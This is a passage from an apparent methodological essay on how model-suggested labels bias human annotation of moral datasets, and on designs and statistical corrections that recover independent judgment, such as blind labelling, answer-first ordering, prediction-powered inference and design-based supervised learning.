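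Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue against screening out suspect judgments in advance. They think people should assess possible distortions while weighing judgments and principles against each other. On this approach, an assisted label is admissible, but someone still has to weigh it, and a dataset that keeps only final labels gives them little information for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also describes judgments as views that the person actually holds, so a label that a reviewer leaves in place without forming a view isn't that reviewer's judgment.

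### Estimating what a group thinks

Whether assisted labels are good enough also depends on how they will be used. Measuring public opinion means estimating the share of people who would give each answer on their own. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can sometimes estimate this share better than a small group of annotators can.

At least 50 US crowd workers of a given gender had said whether they found each of 120 online comments toxic, and the percentage who said yes served as the true figure. Other people and several models then estimated that percentage without seeing the answers. The models' estimates were more accurate than those of individual people. When the group was women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's direct answers.

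The reason is mostly statistical. If a share h of the group would say yes, the average of k independent answers has an expected squared error of

h(1 − h)/k

When a group is evenly divided, using one person's answer to estimate the split is off by 50 percentage points, a squared error of 0.25. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus the variance between its runs, which is usually small. A model that always estimated 70% when the truth was 50% would have a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. Averaging the answers of about six people would give a similar expected error (0.25/6 ≈ 0.04).

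By the same arithmetic, reviewed labels serve this purpose poorly. At an uptake of 0.4, a shared suggestion moves an evenly divided group's average about 20 points from the true split, and recruiting more annotators won't correct the error. A hundred assisted annotators estimate opinion on that item about as accurately as six unaided ones.

If a model's estimate is good, that is a reason to publish it under the model's name. Readers can then compare it with a small sample of unaided answers and correct any bias they find. If reviewers instead defer to the estimate and their labels go into the dataset, those labels will appear to confirm it. Reviewers can't properly check the estimate, because they can't tell from a comment how other people would react to it.

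Amin and colleagues also found that on a second dataset, which covered the safety of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the groups became more specific, and generally as they became less common. Letting models reason at length often made their estimates worse, apparently because they started applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. People were better than most models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

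Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to moral judgments without further testing, and the results on the Reddit dilemmas suggest they are right. On an evenly divided dilemma, the mean verdict of two randomly chosen people would differ from the split by 0.25 on average, less than the 0.34 gap for OpenAI's models. However, those models were giving their own verdicts and might have come closer if asked to predict the commenters' verdicts.

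### Writing norms and scoring models

A company deciding whether its chatbot may tell white lies needs rules that hold up after reflection, so a poll of first reactions isn't enough. A model's list of considerations could help it find such rules, if people test the list against objections. But the rules also need to be acceptable to the people they affect. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats this as a problem of political legitimacy, separate from whether the rules are justified.

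One of its examples is MedEthEx, an early system that learned to give medical ethics advice from a professional ethicist's verdicts. The system required a definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Reviewers who all start from one model's suggestions may produce a similarly narrow set of norms, even though many people took part. Amin and colleagues also accept that direct participation may outweigh statistical accuracy when the stakes are high or the question is about values.

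Schroeder and colleagues showed that a model can score much higher against labels it has influenced. Scoring a model therefore requires reference labels that don't depend on its answers, however good those answers are. Benchmark builders who want considered judgments can give annotators more time, fuller information or arguments written by people on both sides.

Builders can match a label to its first use, but they rarely control what happens to a dataset after they release it, and the label may not suit later uses. For example, Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's entries in ValuePrism, and other researchers then used Kaleido to measure which values people cite.

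### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Much of this dispute is empirical. Experiments could show how far suggestions move people on ordinary moral items, whether a relevant reason moves them more than a verdict alone, and how well models predict the split of opinion on contested questions. Researchers could also give two groups opposite suggestions with reasons, then later show each group the other's suggestion and reasons. If the groups' answers converged, the people who had moved were probably still thinking about the question. If the answers stayed apart, the difference would come from which suggestion each group saw first.

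Other disagreements concern what the data is for. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators call the white lie acceptable, and 30 more do so after reading a model's rationale. Suppose also that all 30 would defend their new answer a month later, even against a good opposing argument. Someone who wants to know what the public thinks should still reject the assisted labels, because the public hasn't read the rationale. Someone writing norms for a chatbot might reasonably prefer them. The two could agree on every experimental result and still want different labels, so a dataset could serve both only if it kept both the original and the assisted labels.

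## Designs that keep or recover independent judgment

A dataset builder who wants both an unassisted and an assisted label has to collect the unassisted one before the annotator sees the model's suggestion. The surest way to keep judgment independent is to hide the suggestion altogether. Other designs show it later, replace it with something less leading, or reserve human labeling for selected items. Most of these give up some independence or some of the time that suggestions save.

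### Labelling without the suggestion

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used blind labelling to check the labels on 229 short descriptions of moral acts. Each act already had a moral foundation and an intensity. A language model had chosen the intensity from five levels, ranging from extreme wrong (such as poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer) to extreme virtue (such as running into a burning building to save a stranger). Three annotators then labelled all 229 acts on forms that showed neither the existing labels nor any model's output.

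The annotators' alpha was 0.895 for foundations and 0.948 for intensity. Their median intensity matched the model's on 207 acts (90.4%, 95% interval 85.9% to 93.6%). Unlike an acceptance rate, this figure is real evidence that the model's labels resemble the ones people choose on their own. The alphas also show that annotators can agree very closely without a shared suggestion. However, many acts came from published sets of examples for psychology experiments, so they were probably easier to label than contested dilemmas.

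The model did much worse where people disagreed. All three annotators chose the same intensity for 191 acts, and the model matched them on 187. On the other 38, it matched their median only 20 times. Zhang and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the human labels, and the result held. They could not have made this check if people had only approved the model's labels.

In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of people without seeing any labels or ratings. Five of the comparisons set someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against someone with two minor virtues. In each of these five, ratings from all ten models favoured the same person, but only 62% of the human choices matched the models' preference. If participants had seen that preference as a suggestion, an uptake of 0.4 would have raised the figure to 77%.

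Blind labeling takes a lot of human work. Checking both labels on 229 acts took 1,374 human judgments, so large projects can usually collect blind labels only for a sample. Remote annotators can also ask a chatbot for help. X-Value's annotators were told not to, but such a rule is hard to enforce.

### Answering before seeing the model's label

Builders who want people to see the model's suggestion can ask them for their own answer before showing it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image. The other eight entered provisional findings first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could make changes.

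Radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. They also agreed more with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.49). The gap in flagged findings came mostly from non-urgent conditions. Its size is uncertain because the study had few participants and used a lenient threshold for significance.

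Answering first didn't measurably slow the work, which took about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Those missed corrections would leave errors in a factual dataset, but they may not matter to a dataset builder who wants people's own moral verdicts.

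Moral verdicts can be less stable. About a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed their verdict after reading a counterargument, and those less confident in their first answer were more likely to do so. The radiologists may have changed so little because they were experts and saw only a flag and a percentage. The builder needs to store the first answer separately because the final one may no longer be independent.

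With both answers recorded, the builder can measure how far each person moved. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people also rate their confidence before and after the advice. On a numerical scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who rates a lie 30 out of 100 for wrongness, sees a suggestion of 70 and settles on 50 has a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 for pathology experts. It also reports that advice influenced them more under time pressure, which is a reason not to reward annotators for speed.

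When annotators label an item before seeing the model's suggestion, their first answer is independent only of that suggestion, since they may have learned the model's tendencies from earlier items. Collecting every first answer before showing any suggestions avoids this, but annotators then have to return to each item.

The language-learning company Duolingo used a related design in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026). Annotators judged what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent, before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then checked some items at random and others where the model disagreed with the annotator. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

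The model still had some influence here, because experts had used GPT-4o's analysis of earlier labels to rewrite the guidelines. For the speaker's gender, agreement between the new and old labels was high in Japanese and Italian (kappas above 0.9) but close to chance in English and Chinese (kappas below 0.1). The sample favoured disputed items, which would lower these figures, but revised guidelines can change labels a great deal.

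Asking for an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people's preferences did not match their performance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Paid annotators may tolerate more inconvenience than customers would, but they may also rush.

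### Evidence in place of a verdict

A model can also help without recommending an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of an AI assistant's output, which included search results, quotes from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

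The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Seeing search results and quotes, but not the assistant's verdict, raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, these workers did no worse than unaided workers (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

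In a later round with more experienced workers, search results and quotes no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

A tool could point out facts that annotators might miss, such as the savings at stake in the friend's business plan, though no web page settles a moral dilemma. It could also present considerations on both sides. Jain and colleagues tried something similar, showing workers one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The arguments neither helped workers when the assistant's verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the workers may have ignored them. If annotators of moral items also ignored such arguments, their answers would stay independent, but the builder would have paid them to read material that had no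 effect.

A selection of evidence can still lean one way. A model that lists three reasons for a lie and one against it has more or less made a suggestion. Order matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary influenced opinions more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Annotators should therefore read the item before anything a model has written about it, and a two-sided display should vary which side comes first.

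None of these experiments used moral labels. A builder who tries an evidence-only display should compare the results with blind labels, because even balanced considerations may change the spread of answers.

### Equal effort for accepting and rejecting

Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when a correction takes extra work. A form should therefore start blank and let reviewers choose any label with one click. Any rationale field should appear whichever label the reviewer chooses. An "unsure" button would help reviewers who doubt a label but have no better one in mind.

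Defaults can influence answers even without a suggested label. The form that Fogliato and colleagues used preset every finding to "no", so a radiologist who overlooked a finding recorded it as absent. A blank field would have shown that the radiologist had not answered.

These changes add little work, apart from writing rationales. But they remove only one reason for accepting suggestions, the extra effort of disagreeing. In the trolley experiments, advice changed verdicts even though disagreeing took no extra effort. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, opening a task with some wrong suggestions made no difference, though it might have been expected to put reviewers on their guard.

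### Sending people only the doubtful items

FULCRA saved effort by having people review only the labels on which GPT-4 was inconsistent. In a more elaborate version that Megagon Labs described in 2024, a language model labels every item and explains its labels. A second model, the verifier, scores each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a common method based on the first model's own probabilities.

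Megagon Labs also tested what people should see when they relabel an item. On one of two tasks, annotators were more accurate with the model's label and explanation than with the label alone or no help. On the other, the help made no significant difference. But when the model's label was wrong, seeing it made people less accurate, and adding the explanation didn't prevent this. The verifier picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, so showing those labels to the people relabeling the items is particularly risky.

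A bigger weakness, which FULCRA shares, is that nobody checks the items on which the model is confident. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. Of the 1,918 sentences, they assigned people the 280 with a confidence of 0.62 or less. Combining these human ratings with the model's ratings of the rest raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. But their figures imply that the model was wrong on about 236 sentences and that only about 111 of these were among the 280, so more than half of its errors were in sentences that this procedure leaves to the model.

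Jain and colleagues' model tended to be less confident when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained only 0.4 percentage points from the same approach, because their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

On moral items, confidence may be an even poorer guide, because a model can give the same verdict every time on a question that divides people. Using several models doesn't solve this. The models' ratings agreed on all five of Zhang and colleagues' divisive comparisons, so a builder who asked people to judge only the cases where the models disagreed would have sent them none of the five.

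Adding a random sample of the confident items would reveal such cases. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a pipeline for clinical trial documents that sends experts both low-confidence items and a random sample. For moral labels, the sample should include items with every verdict, unlike X-Value's one-sided recheck. People should also label the sample without seeing the model's verdicts, or they may approve its confident mistakes.

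### Measuring influence with 1,000 blind labels

To find out how far suggestions moved the labels, a builder needs some annotators to work without them, like Schroeder and colleagues' control group. Suppose a project has 10,000 moral items and needs one verdict for each. The builder could proceed as follows:

1. Have the model label all 10,000 items, and store its labels.
2. Draw 1,000 items at random, giving every item the same chance.
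3. Divide the annotators at random into two groups. One labels the 1,000 items without suggestions, and the other reviews the remaining 9,000 with them. Both use the same guidelines and form.
4. Compare how often each group's labels match the model's.

Suppose the blind labels match the model's on 700 of the 1,000 items, and the reviewers keep 8,100 of the 9,000 suggestions. The blind agreement rate is 70%, and its standard error is

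√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 70% plus or minus 2.8 points. The acceptance rate is 20 points higher than the blind rate, a gap far too large to be chance. By the acceptance formula given earlier, uptake is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67.

This calculation treats the 1,000 labels as independent, but labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose 20 annotators label 50 items each, and the correlation between any two of a person's results (match or mismatch) is 0.05. The variance is then 3.45 times as large (1 + 49 × 0.05), and the standard error rises to 2.7 points. With 200 annotators labelling five items each, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Tamura and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they counted 260 judgments from 130 people as roughly 212 independent ones.

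One blind label per item measures overall agreement with the model, but not how much people disagree with each other. If a second person labelled 300 of the 1,000 items blind, the builder could calculate unassisted inter-annotator agreement and report it beside the assisted figure. Estimates for small groups of items will be rough. For 100 evenly contested items, the standard error of the agreement rate is 5 percentage points, even with independent labels. A builder who cares most about such items can sample more of them, as long as each item's chance of selection is known.

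Showing some annotators the opposite of the model's verdict would give a second estimate of how much they follow suggestions. Comparing their labels with blind labels would also show whether "wrong" and "acceptable" influence annotators equally. But the builder would be giving people verdicts that the model hadn't reached, and might change their views. This is easier to defend if annotators agree beforehand to see some altered suggestions and learn afterwards which ones they were. The builder should also keep the resulting labels out of the main dataset. Knowing that some suggestions are altered may make annotators more careful than usual, so the experiment could underestimate the normal effect. Withholding suggestions avoids these problems.

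### Prediction-powered inference

Blind labels can also correct estimates for the whole dataset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. A builder could use it to estimate what share of verdicts would be "acceptable" if people had labelled all the items unaided:

1. Calculate the share of "acceptable" labels that the model gave to the 9,000 items without blind labels. Suppose it is 71%.
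2. Compare the model with people on the 1,000 blind items. If the model called 70% acceptable and people called 58% acceptable, the model was 12 points too lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the rectifier.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the first figure, which gives 71 − 12 = 59%.

The standard error depends on how much the model's labels vary and how much they differ from people's:

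√(variance of the differences/1,000 + variance of the model's labels/9,000)

If the model and the people differ on 30% of items, as in the plan above, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The blind labels alone have a standard error of 1.6 points, so adding the model's labels makes this estimate less precise. The model's labels are more useful when the model predicts people well. If it differed from them on only 10% of items and was 6 points too lenient, the standard error would be 1.1 points, about what the builder would get from twice as many blind labels.

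*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version of the method that gives the model's labels an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 removes their effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example with 30% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points.

The correction fails if the people labeling the items saw the model's suggestions. If the 1,000 labels had come from reviewers with an uptake of 0.67, they would have differed from the model's on only 10% of items, and the model would have seemed 4 points too lenient instead of 12. The estimate would then be 67% instead of 59%, and although it would be less accurate, it would look more precise because its standard error would be only 1.1 points.

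### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know more than an overall share, such as whether people judge a lie more harshly when a woman tells it. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for such questions called design-based supervised learning. Applied to suggested labels, it has four steps:

1. Choose items for blind labelling at random. Every item must have a known chance of selection, π, that is greater than zero.
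2. Train a statistical model to predict the blind labels from the suggested labels and other features of the items. Divide the items into groups, and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the others.
3. Calculate a corrected value for every item, g + (R/π)(Y − g). Here g is the prediction, Y is the blind label (1 for "acceptable", 0 for "wrong"), and R is 1 if the item has a blind label and 0 if it doesn't.
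4. Use the corrected values in the analysis in place of the labels.

Suppose the prediction for an item is 0.6 and π, the chance that it gets a blind label, is 0.1. Without a blind label, the item keeps the value 0.6. If a person blindly labels it acceptable, the value becomes 0.6 + 0.4/0.1, or 4.6. If they label it wrong, the value becomes 0.6 − 0.6/0.1, or −5.4. These values make no sense as verdicts on one item, but each blind-labelled item represents ten, so on average the corrections cancel the errors in the predictions. The method can therefore correct averages and comparisons between groups, but not individual labels.

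Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled texts for misinformation with an accuracy of 77.6%. When they used only the model's labels to estimate the share of misinformation, their 95% intervals contained the true value 0.6% of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the intervals contained it 96.2% of the time.

The method assumes that the human labels are right, and Egami and colleagues acknowledge that it can be sensitive to errors in them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses this by adding expert review. In its simulations, two people label a random tenth of the items and an expert decides the labels for some of those items. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also review some cases where the two people agree, since they may share a mistake. This design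 reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

Chew and Williams define the correct label on a subjective task as the one the expert procedure would produce. For moral data, it is therefore crucial that the expert doesn't see the model's suggestion. Otherwise, the method will recover the verdicts the expert reached with the model's help, even if the statistics work well.

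### What a dataset should disclose

Readers can judge these safeguards only if papers describe them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025 reported 2,667 human annotation tasks. They used a Gemini model to extract the details, after checking that it matched a human-made reference about as well as people matched each other.

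The papers usually reported how annotators were recruited (90.4% of tasks) and how many items people had labelled (86.0%). They reported much less often whether annotators had received training (18.7%) or whether the guidelines were available (34.1%). Papers that used annotation to evaluate models reported less than those that used it to build datasets. Reporting improved over the period, but with no clear jump after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Readers can't check the work when details are missing, though the gaps don't prove that it was careless.

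Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report training, pay, quality control and access to guidelines for every annotation task. They also want papers that use models as annotators to report the exact model, prompts and settings. Their basic list for human annotation doesn't mention whether people saw a model's label before choosing their own, which matters most for a dataset of reviewed labels. Before calling a moral dataset human-verified, its builders should disclose:

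- whether reviewers saw a suggested label or rationale, and whether they had already recorded an answer;
- which model and prompts produced the suggestions, and whether a model also helped to select items, write guidelines or check annotators' work;
- what share of the items people reviewed, and how the builders chose them;
- what reviewers had to do to accept, reject or replace a label, and whether they could answer "unsure";
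- who the reviewers were, how many judged each item, and what training, guidelines and pay they received;
- how many items people labelled blind, how the builders selected those items, and how often the blind labels matched the model's;
- inter-annotator agreement with and without suggestions;
- whether the release includes each suggested label, each person's first answer and each final answer.
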